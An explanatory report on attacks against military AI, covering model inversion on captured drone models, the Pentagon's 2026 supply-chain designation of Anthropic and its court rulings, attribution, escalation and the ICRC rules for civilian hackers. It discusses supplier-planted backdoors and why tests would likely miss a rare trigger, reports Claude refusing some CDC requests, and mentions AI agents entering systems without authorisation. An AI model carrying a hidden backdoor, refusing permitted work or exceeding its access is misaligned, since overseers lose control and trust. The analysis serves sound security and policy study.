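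An enemy who captures a drone can study its hardware for months without having to break into a network. Encrypting the drone's storage helps less than it would on a laptop, because the drone has to start without anyone typing a password and so may carry its own key. The crew could instead load the key into temporary memory before take-off, so that it is erased when the drone loses power. But if the drone restarted in flight, it would also lose the key and could no longer load its recognition model.

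Attackers may also be able to exploit flaws in commercial chips. Researchers from two American universities tested seven AI accelerators, the chips that run models on phones, cameras and other small devices. The New Indian Express reports that the researchers got six to perform privileged operations for malicious applications. The security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in several Qualcomm chipsets that could expose stored data and sometimes give an attacker full control. Neither the researchers nor Kaspersky tested military drones, but a drone made from commercial parts could contain similar chips.

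An enemy who captures a drone gets a copy of its model, which they can use to design camouflage against it or to choose which weights to change if they get the chance to tamper with other drones. Capturing one drone doesn't itself let them alter the model on the others.

### Recovering training data from a captured model

A captured model may also reveal something about the pictures its developers trained it on, even though those pictures aren't stored on the drone. In NC State University's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025), researcher Joshua Kalyanapu distinguishes this kind of privacy attack from stealing something in a system's memory, such as the model itself.

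Model inversion is a privacy attack in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from a model. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring how vulnerable military models are to it. The US Military Academy sponsored the work, and one of the researchers, Nathaniel Bastian, manages DARPA's SABER programme.

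Their main attack starts with a generated picture and adjusts it until the model responds as strongly as possible to, say, a tank. In symbols, the attacker solves

maximise over z: s(G(z))

Here G is a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture, and s is the strength of the captured model's response for "tank". The resulting picture tends to contain whatever the model learned to associate with tanks.

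For the military test, Shumaker and colleagues trained a model on public pictures of five kinds of vehicle: air defence, self-propelled artillery, tanks, and two families of armoured troop carriers, the BMP and the BTR. They reconstructed 50 pictures of each kind and ran every experiment 30 times. They scored the reconstructions on four measures, with higher percentages meaning that the model leaked more.

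| Measure | What it tests | General tools | Tools tuned on the training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether a separate classifier recognises the reconstructed vehicles | 100% | 97% |
| Feature | Whether an AI's written descriptions of the pictures lead to the right kind of vehicle | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label | Whether an AI picks the right kind directly from the pictures | 25.8% | 33.2% |
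| Model stealing | How well a classifier trained further on the reconstructions recognises the original training pictures | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Average | | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Shumaker and colleagues class anything below 55 per cent as low risk and anything above 65 per cent as high risk, so the military model was low-risk in both trials. The quality score inflates the average because, as they explain, the process saves only reconstructions that the target model already classifies correctly. The other three measures average 21 per cent with general tools and 29 per cent with tuned ones. Guessing among five kinds of vehicle would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so the general tools revealed almost nothing. The tuned tools did slightly better, but the researchers tuned them on the target's own training pictures, which a real enemy wouldn't have.

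This result offers armies little reassurance, because the target model was inaccurate. It classified only about 70 per cent of its test pictures correctly, and Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low risk scores partly to this. A model of the same design, VGG16, classified 95 per cent of pictures correctly across ten everyday categories, such as animals and vehicles, and its risk score reached 69 per cent. A more accurate military detector may therefore leak more. A different design could reduce the risk, since ResNet50, another common one, had a risk score of about 56 per cent on the same pictures.

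The four measures mostly show whether an enemy can work out what a model recognises. If the enemy learns that a drone's model has a category for a certain air-defence vehicle, it knows that the drone's owner is looking for that vehicle. Recovering a particular photograph could be worse, because the background might show where a reconnaissance drone had flown. Shumaker and colleagues tried an attack aimed at specific training pictures, but only on the everyday collection. It took up to 48 hours on two older graphics processors.

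## The model's supplier as a suspected saboteur: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The company that trains a model can build in whatever behaviour it likes before delivery, while an intruder who wants to alter the model's weights must first break into the machine that holds them. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cited this power when it designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. At the time, the war with Iran was in its first week and Claude was running language tools inside Maven. The government has produced no evidence that Anthropic ever sabotaged a model.

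### Two limits in a contract

The most detailed public record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision.

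The Pentagon accepted these limits at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

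Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier could hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

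Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the following day.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo setting out the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about 1 September.

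### The two laws behind the designation

Hegseth used two laws, and the difference between them decided the litigation. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and doesn't mention an adversary.

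Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Lin blocked the government's orders and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

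### The government's argument

Michael argued in his memo that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. The Pentagon would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

He later gave the court several reasons for distrusting Anthropic. In December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack may not have time to call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that in 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

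Each incident has a milder explanation. The phone call was part of an offer to allow exceptions. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The government's technical argument changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his declaration of 24 March, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were saying their true concern was that Anthropic could deliver a new version it had secretly poisoned in advance, not that it had real-time access.

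This later argument is much stronger. In experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and in work on object detectors the most reliable attacks came from people who controlled the training. A supplier controls all of the training, including the choice of documents, and knows a good deal about how customers test models.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical product reserves control over lawful military uses. Planners need to know what a tool will do, and even an honest supplier can make that harder to predict by setting firm limits on its use. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would secretly harm the military.

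### What Anthropic says it can reach

Anthropic replied that it has no access to the model after handing it over. According to sworn statements from its staff, it can't see the military's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The model doesn't change on its own. A new version is a separate model that has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before the Pentagon approves it. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores.

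Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the two limits it was fighting for. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic might not have found out, and if it had, its remedy would have been a complaint under the contract.

These statements come from an interested party. But the government runs or rents the systems in question and could have shown a connection back to Anthropic if one existed. It didn't dispute the statements, and it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. It also didn't claim that its own audit of Anthropic's software had found anything malicious.

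### Three ways to run a supplier's model

Whether a supplier can interfere depends mostly on where the model runs and who approves changes. In the table, each arrangement is assumed to work as its operator intends.

| | On the supplier's servers | In a government cloud, with supplier updates | As a fixed file the government holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier stop it? | Yes, at once, by closing the account | Not the running version, though it can withhold later ones | No, unless the software needs a licence check |
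| Can the supplier change it? | Yes, between one question and the next | Only through an update, so approval matters | No, but anything planted before delivery remains |
| Can the supplier observe its use? | Yes, because the prompts reach its machines | Only if logs or error reports go back to it | No, if the network blocks outgoing traffic |
| What can the operator verify? | Little beyond the answers | Which version is running, how it tested, and what traffic leaves | That the file matches its signed hash and hasn't changed since testing |

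Michael's memo describes a model on the supplier's servers. The arrangement in the court record falls between the other two columns, because the government's side holds a static model and accepts replacements only after testing them. SpaceX could slow Ukrainian terminals because it still ran the network they used, but Anthropic has no comparable control over a model it has delivered.

The reply is incomplete, however, because the system around a static model can change. Claude's answers in Maven also depend on the instructions that Palantir's software puts before each question, the documents it retrieves, and any filter on the output. Someone who edits those instructions can change the answers without changing the model's weights, and a cloud company can switch off the computers. If the Pentagon fears an interruption in the middle of an operation, the companies running these parts of the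 system probably have more power to cause one than Anthropic does.

Staff also need to review each update before approving it. If they install new versions automatically because they trust the supplier, a government cloud gives little more protection against a poisoned model than the supplier's own servers would.

### Refusal, withdrawal and sabotage

Michael's argument ran together three things a supplier might do, which an operator would notice in very different ways.

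A model may refuse a task because its maker openly trained it to. The user sees the refusal at once and can give the job to a person or another model. A refusal at a bad moment can still be dangerous, but testers can look for refusals beforehand. If a model refuses 3 in every 1,000 of the tasks an army intends to give it, testers who try 1,000 typical tasks have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal (1 − 0.997^1000).

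A supplier may also withdraw its service. It can do this overnight if the model runs on its own servers. If it has already delivered the model to the military, it can only stop providing new versions and help, so the military keeps a working tool that gradually becomes outdated. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would make a withdrawal less harmful.

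Sabotage would mean a hidden behaviour that the supplier denies. If a secret trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, the same 1,000 tests would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The trigger would appear about ten times in ten million real prompts, and each wrong answer might look like an ordinary mistake.

That calculation supports the government's later argument, but it understates how hard the sabotage would be. Anthropic would have to guess, months in advance, which words would appear in the operations it objected to but not in the Pentagon's tests, which imitate real uses. It couldn't see the prompts, so it wouldn't know whether the trigger had worked, and a single employee disclosing the sabotage could ruin the company.

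A supplier planning sabotage would also have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. By refusing publicly, Anthropic lost the Pentagon's trust and invited closer inspection of everything it delivered. The refusal is therefore weak evidence against a secret plan. It doesn't rule out a dishonest employee acting alone, but every AI company has that risk, including any that replaces Anthropic.

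### What the courts found

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond. She also found no "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She read Section 3252 as covering covert acts by adversaries, which do not include a company's open arguments about contract terms. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

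She gave weight to the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and Michael was still seeking a deal by e-mail after the designation. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, which the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Michael's e-mail is the most damaging to the government's case. The Mythos talks are slightly less damaging, because an agency can check a software flaw identified by a model more easily than a summary of thousands of intelligence reports.

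She found for Anthropic on testing because the company submitted evidence that the Pentagon tests each model thoroughly, and the government offered nothing to show that the tests would miss a planted flaw. But nobody demonstrated in court that such tests can find a well-hidden backdoor, and the research on poisoning gives good reason to doubt that they can.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He relied on Anthropic's own statement that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and held that this counts as manipulating the product under the 2018 act. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that they made no difference, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court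 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges also said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, and it also cited the past refusals. However, the Pentagon must test and approve any update first.

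Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Whether or not she reads the statute correctly, her objection is persuasive on security grounds. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If an announced refusal counts as manipulation, buyers can no longer tell from the label "supply-chain risk" whether a supplier is dishonest or merely restrictive.

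Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude or planned to. The courts also did not determine how often Claude Gov would refuse lawful military work or whether the Pentagon's tests could expose a deliberate backdoor.

### The position at the end of 2026

Anthropic has defeated the Section 3252 designation, but the one under the 2018 act remains in force. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

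On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the Pentagon had found its reasons after making its decision, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still undecided when that article appeared on 20 November.

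### Replacing a model in a system already in use

Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that it couldn't do so immediately. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it made no sense to call a product dangerous and also require its maker to keep supplying it. The two positions do conflict, but only partly, since a military may have to keep using a tool it distrusts until a replacement works.

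Judge Lin's order includes Anthropic's estimate that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but no figure for the cost of replacing Claude in Maven. The work of replacing it is fairly predictable. Engineers write instructions to suit one model, and other software is built to read that model's answers in a certain format. If Claude gives a position as a military grid reference and its replacement gives latitude and longitude, the mapping software may reject the report or put the symbol in the wrong place.

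Someone then has to check the new model's answers. Suppose a system uses a language model for 200 tasks and staff test each with 50 examples. Checking the 10,000 answers at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or roughly two weeks for ten people working on nothing else. In March 2026 the people best able to judge those answers were also needed for the war.

A new model with the same average score as Claude may not be a safe substitute, because it can make different mistakes. If both models answer 95 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly, each makes 500 mistakes, and the new model could get up to 500 questions wrong that Claude got right. Analysts who have learned where Claude tends to fail would then be looking for errors in the wrong places.

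Contractors had similar trouble. Their trade associations told Judge Lin that companies had to re-engineer products they sold to the government and had no clear guidance on work that Claude had helped to produce. A company can remove a model from a product, but it may be unable to find every piece of code the model helped to write. The disruption also reached non-military work, as one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

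The Pentagon could switch suppliers more easily next time if it kept a second supplier's model tested and ready inside Maven. But it would have to repeat much of the testing whenever either supplier delivered a new version.

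## Attribution and escalation when several parties interfere

In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon knew which company it suspected. When a battlefield network malfunctions, the culprit could be an enemy military unit, a proxy, a volunteer or a criminal, and several of them may have been inside the network at once. The cause could also be a software error, with no attack at all. The victim may have to choose between these explanations within hours, and a wrong choice could lead it to fire missiles at the wrong country.

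### What investigators have to establish

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. With a military AI system, investigators first have to show that there was an attack. Suppose they are 80 per cent sure that a run of false detections was caused by an attack. If it was, they are 80 per cent sure that a certain group did it, and if so, 80 per cent sure that a foreign army directed the group. The chance that the foreign army was behind the false detections is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. A minister who is given the three figures separately could easily be far more confident than that.

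Linking an attack to a state is often the hardest part of attribution. In *Civilian hackers in war*, Rodenhäuser (2026), a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes that most hacker groups' links to states are either non-existent or blurred. Some states benefit from this ambiguity. According to *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, Russia's disposable sabotage networks give Moscow room to manoeuvre, and AI agents that adapt on their own could make such activity cheaper and more persistent.

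The amount of damage is poor evidence of who caused it. Rodenhäuser points out that the harm hackers cause depends partly on how exposed the target is, so a small group can do a lot of damage to a badly defended system. AI agents also reached real computer systems without authorisation in 2026, so an agent could be the source of an intrusion that no state ordered.

Companies may hold much of the evidence of who interfered with a military system. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a 2026 study of military command and control, finds that dependence on commercial clouds, satellites and cables complicates attribution. An army might need logs from a cloud provider in one country and a satellite operator in another to trace a single false report.

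### Shared tools, borrowed access and false credit

Investigators often identify hackers by their tools, but this works less well when hackers share tools. Some volunteer groups have thousands of hackers in their channels and give members automated tools (ICRC, 2023).

Suppose a military unit and a volunteer group seem equally likely to have broken into a server. Investigators then find a program that the unit uses in 60 per cent of its break-ins and the volunteers use in 3 per cent of theirs. The unit is now 20 times as likely as the volunteers to be responsible, a probability of about 95 per cent. But if the unit has shared the program with the volunteers, and they now use it in 40 per cent of their break-ins, the probability is only 60 per cent, and investigators who don't know about the sharing will still report 95 per cent.

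Several intruders can also use the same account. A criminal might steal an officer's password and sell it to an intelligence service, while a hacktivist finds the same password in a leaked file. The victim's log would show one account copying a map, changing a target's position and defacing a web page. Differences in timing, devices and internet addresses might help the victim tell the three intruders apart. But if the intelligence service had also taken over the hacktivist's server and sent its commands from there, those differences wouldn't help much, and the victim would probably blame the hacktivist for everything.

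A hacktivist group might claim an attack that someone else carried out, because claims bring attention. More than 60 groups claimed attacks in the first days of the Iran war. In 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency and the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine both took credit for the same attack on a Russian drone-software project. A group can support its claim by publishing details that only an intruder would know, such as the exact time a value was changed and what it was before. This is good evidence that the group had access, but another intruder could have made the change while the group watched.

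Working out who is behind an attack takes time. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI and then moved to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. The games were about domestic unrest rather than a hacked targeting system, but an army under fire would probably have even less time.

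### Model errors that look like attacks

Suppose a detector reports 100,000 objects a day and 1 per cent of the reports are wrong. If the errors are independent, about two days in three will have between 969 and 1,031 errors. An attacker who adds 50 errors a day is hard to notice at first, because chance would produce at least that many extra errors about one day in 18. After nine days, the 450 added errors would be almost five times the usual variation for that period, so chance would be very unlikely to explain them.

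A week of fog could easily add more errors than the attacker did. The army can count those errors only if someone checks the reports against the truth. A sensible test is to run a trusted copy of the model on the same pictures. If the copy makes the same mistakes, nobody has altered the working model's weights since the army stored the copy. The cause could still be the weather, disguised objects or poisoned training data.

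The confusion can also help a state escape blame. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) predicts that adversaries will explain AI-enabled attacks as accidents or a loss of control. Such excuses will become more plausible as weapons act alone more often. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026). If a similar drone hit a town across the border in Poland, Russia could blame a software fault or a Ukrainian hacker. Poland would need the drone's records to disprove either story.

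### Iran's claim to have taken over an American drone

A public claim of hacking can stay unsettled for years. In December 2011 Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of a secret American reconnaissance drone, an RQ-170, and landed it near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. Earlier reports had said Iran shot it down. American officials said only that they had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan. President Obama later acknowledged that the captured aircraft was American and asked Iran to return it.

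An Iranian engineer claimed to The Christian Science Monitor that Iran captured the drone by jamming its control links, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sending it false satellite-navigation signals. According to the engineer, the drone landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by an inertial system, not by satellite. An inertial system works out an aircraft's position from its measured movements and needs no outside signal. The objection is serious, but some aircraft use satellite positions to correct the small errors that build up in an inertial system. If the RQ-170 did so, false signals might have led it off course.

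The drone's condition didn't settle the matter either. It looked largely intact on Iranian television. Dan Goure, an American defence analyst, thought this ruled out an engine or navigation failure and left either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command-and-control system. But some American officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and Iran had reassembled it and hidden the damage. Another official said there was no indication that hostile fire had brought it down, but that doesn't exclude jamming.

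In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory. If the video was genuine, Iranian engineers had read some of the stored data, which they could have done after an ordinary crash. Recordings of the false signals, or a flight log showing the drone's estimated position drifting away from its real one, would have been much better evidence of a takeover. Iran had an obvious reason to boast, as did the United States to blame a malfunction, so the takeover remains an allegation.

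### RAND Europe's study of strategic stability

Mistakes about who attacked, or whether anyone did, could make a war spread. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which RAND Europe published for the British Foreign Office on 29 September 2026, looks at how attacks on military AI might affect strategic stability. RAND's command-and-control study defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force, for example by striking first.

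RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises the results of five scenarios the researchers worked through, and lists several ways in which such attacks could do harm. One is that if adversaries and allies believe Britain's AI systems are vulnerable, British defence becomes less credible to both, even if they are wrong. A hacktivist's false claim of a break-in could therefore do some of the damage of a real one.

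RAND also warns that attackers may have the advantage when the target is an AI system. One reason, according to Saltini, is that making a model more resilient often makes it perform less accurately. An attacker who finds a flaw may also want to use it before the owner repairs it, which in a crisis is a reason to strike early. The advantage can't be universal, though, since Zhang and colleagues, also at RAND, judged in 2022 that many attacks that hide objects from AI were impractical.

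A victim may be unable to tell an attack from a fragile model's ordinary failure, and this erodes trust. A government that suspects its rival may treat a fault as sabotage, and it will then take the rival's honest denial for a lie. The number of suspects grows as attack techniques spread to groups outside governments.

The most dangerous path to escalation involves nuclear weapons. Conventional and nuclear forces can share command, control and communications systems, so an attack meant for one could hit the other. For example, hackers might disable a satellite link to cut off drone video, without knowing that the link also carries warnings of missile launches. The owner would lose part of its nuclear warning system during a war and might suspect that a nuclear attack was coming.

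AI outside the nuclear forces can add to the danger of escalation even without any hacking. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that AI may leave leaders less time to decide and that an opaque recommendation can push them towards acting. If an attacker has corrupted the recommendation, leaders have less time to notice and more pressure to act on it.

RAND recommends that governments treat attacks on AI as a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. It advises them to raise the risk in international talks on AI, share information about incidents and attribution with allies, and review every significant attack. It also advises them to train people outside the technical teams, build fallbacks and recovery plans, and agree on red lines, possible responses and ways to communicate with adversaries.

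Reviews would improve attribution over the years, but they come too late to help in the crisis being reviewed. In the first hours of a crisis, a telephone line to the suspected state is probably more useful, even though the person who answers may lie. The scenarios support these precautions by showing how events could go wrong, but they don't show how likely any of those events is.

### The Atlantic Council's workshop

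Six months earlier, the Atlantic Council had published Kunertova's study, which NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded. Kunertova concludes that military AI doesn't create vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. But the consequences can be worse, because forces that depend on AI may lose their ability to see and decide when it fails.

Kunertova began with published documents and interviews, then tested her assumptions at a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington. Policy experts and scholars held two discussions and could later repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They considered one case about autonomous weapons and another about a decision-support system. Afterwards she wrote scenarios that varied how much military advantage AI brings and how threatened adversaries feel by it.

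The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind reconnaissance sensors, spread misinformation, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, because of phishing, manipulation and lost skills. They ranked data and algorithms next and computing power last. Ukraine's experience with stolen Delta passwords fits their judgement about people, but the strikes on Amazon's data centres, which began the month the study appeared, make the low ranking of computing power look doubtful.

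Participants also discussed a fast AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region, and ranked seven responses by how escalatory they seemed.

| Response | How participants placed it |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and electronic warfare | First, often together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers | Second |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, not at once |
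| A nuclear weapon designed to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Least probable and most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

The ranking reflects other considerations besides danger. Participants set sanctions apart because they are slow, not because they are more escalatory than a missile strike. Kunertova doesn't say how many people took part or how much they disagreed, so the order is best read as a rough summary of the discussion.

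The workshop concluded that using AI in an attack doesn't by itself escalate a conflict, and that the target, physical damage and casualties matter more. This is plausible, but the drone scenario tested a response to an enemy's use of AI, not to an enemy's interference with NATO's AI. On interference, Kunertova herself concludes that attacks on AI systems that a force needs in order to operate may justify a stronger response than an ordinary exchange of cyberattacks.

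### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies conclude that interference is hard to tell from malfunction and that this confusion could lead to miscalculation. They recommend fallbacks and advance talks between governments about what would count as serious escalation. There is no public case of an attack on a military AI model causing a crisis, so neither study is based on one.

Kunertova and RAND differ in emphasis on how worrying this is. Kunertova thinks the most plausible future is one in which good cyber hygiene and reliable power keep the risks manageable, while RAND doesn't think technical protection alone is enough. These positions are closer than they sound, because a familiar kind of break-in can still have an unfamiliar effect. For example, a stolen password may now give access to a system that helps choose a thousand targets in a day.

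Kunertova's claim about familiar vulnerabilities applies better to how intruders get in than to attacks on what a model has learned. An army that paints a pattern on its lorries to mislead an enemy's future detector doesn't break into any system, and the detector's owner has no flaw to patch in the usual sense. Armies have always used deception, so this is partly old, but ordinary network security won't detect it.

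The sharpest practical disagreement is over what to tell the enemy. RAND wants clear red lines and channels of communication with adversaries. Kunertova wants NATO to agree on its thresholds internally without disclosing exactly what they are, and to keep its sensitive AI systems opaque, so that an attacker can't predict the consequences of interfering. Ambiguity may deter a careful government, but it is less useful against one that doesn't realise a satellite link carries nuclear warnings. NATO could reasonably keep its models secret and still tell adversaries privately that it would treat interference with nuclear warning systems as extremely serious.

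Kunertova also wants allies to give commanders authority in advance to respond when time is short. This is sensible for isolating a network or switching to a backup, because a mistake does little harm and is reversible. Authority to strike back is much riskier, since the commander may have to use it before anyone knows whether there was an attack.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to cyber operations that have a link, or nexus, to an armed conflict, but it doesn't prohibit hacking as such. To decide whether that link exists, international courts have asked whether the conflict played a substantial part in the person's ability or decision to act, in how they acted, or in their purpose. A volunteer who hacks an army out of anger at the war meets that test, unlike a thief in the same country who steals purely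 for money.

The ICRC's *Eight rules for “civilian hackers” during war* defines an "attack" as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage, disable or destroy objects, whether directly or indirectly. The ICRC says that data is "arguably" an object too, so it is less certain whether an operation that only deletes files is an attack.

Copying maps from a soldier's tablet is spying, not an attack. Using a wiper to disable an army's modems is an attack, though it may be lawful, since an army's equipment is a military objective. Kunertova asks whether poisoning an adversary's data should count as an offensive cyber operation for NATO. Under the ICRC's definition of an attack, the answer depends on the harm the poisoner could expect. Poisoning that makes a supply forecast slightly worse might not qualify, but poisoning that makes a drone identify ambulances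 as tanks clearly would.

### The rules for civilian hackers

The ICRC published eight rules for civilian hackers in October 2023. They restate existing law in plain language:

1. Don't direct cyberattacks at civilian objects.
2. Don't use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian objects alike.
3. When planning an attack on a military target, do everything feasible to spare civilians.
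4. Don't carry out any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Don't attack things that people need to survive, such as drinking water, or sites that can release dangerous forces, such as dams.
6. Don't threaten violence to terrorise civilians.
7. Don't encourage or help others to break the law of war.
8. Follow these rules even if the enemy doesn't.

ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) says that both civilians who conduct cyber operations in wartime and employees of technology companies must learn and respect the rules that apply to them. Rodenhäuser adds that breaking most of these rules can be a war crime, and that courts have long applied the law of war crimes to private individuals, including German industrialists after the Second World War.

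A civilian hacker who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack while doing so. Lawyers usually ask whether the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it aims to help one side against the other. If all three are true, the enemy may lawfully attack the hacker, even with a missile, and the hacker's computer may become a target as well. Rodenhäuser warns that armed forces may misjudge who has lost protection. An army that traces an intrusion to a hacked home computer could bomb a family that knew nothing about it.

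### A hacktivist who changes a target

Suppose a hacktivist logs in to an enemy army's targeting system with a stolen password. The hacktivist moves a rocket launcher's symbol from a wood to a block of flats, the army shells the building, and 12 people die.

The operation was linked to the war and deaths were foreseeable, so it was very probably an attack, even though the hacktivist fired no weapon. The fact that the targeting system was a military objective doesn't excuse the hacktivist. If the hacktivist chose the building because people lived there, the attack was directed at civilians and could be a war crime.

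Suppose instead that the hacktivist wanted the army to waste its shells, and scrambled a hundred positions at random without checking what was there. The hacktivist would then have committed a different kind of wrong, by carrying on when the ICRC tells hackers who don't understand what their access could do to stop. A war crime would probably be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would have to establish what the hacktivist knew and intended.

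A hacktivist who puts a false position into an army's targeting data, leading an officer to fire and kill people, probably loses protection from attack while making the changes. A lawyer could argue that the hacktivist didn't directly cause the deaths, because the officer decided to fire. But corrupting the data directly harms the army's military operations, which may be enough to remove protection even if nobody dies. The army doesn't escape responsibility either, since it had its own duty to check the target.

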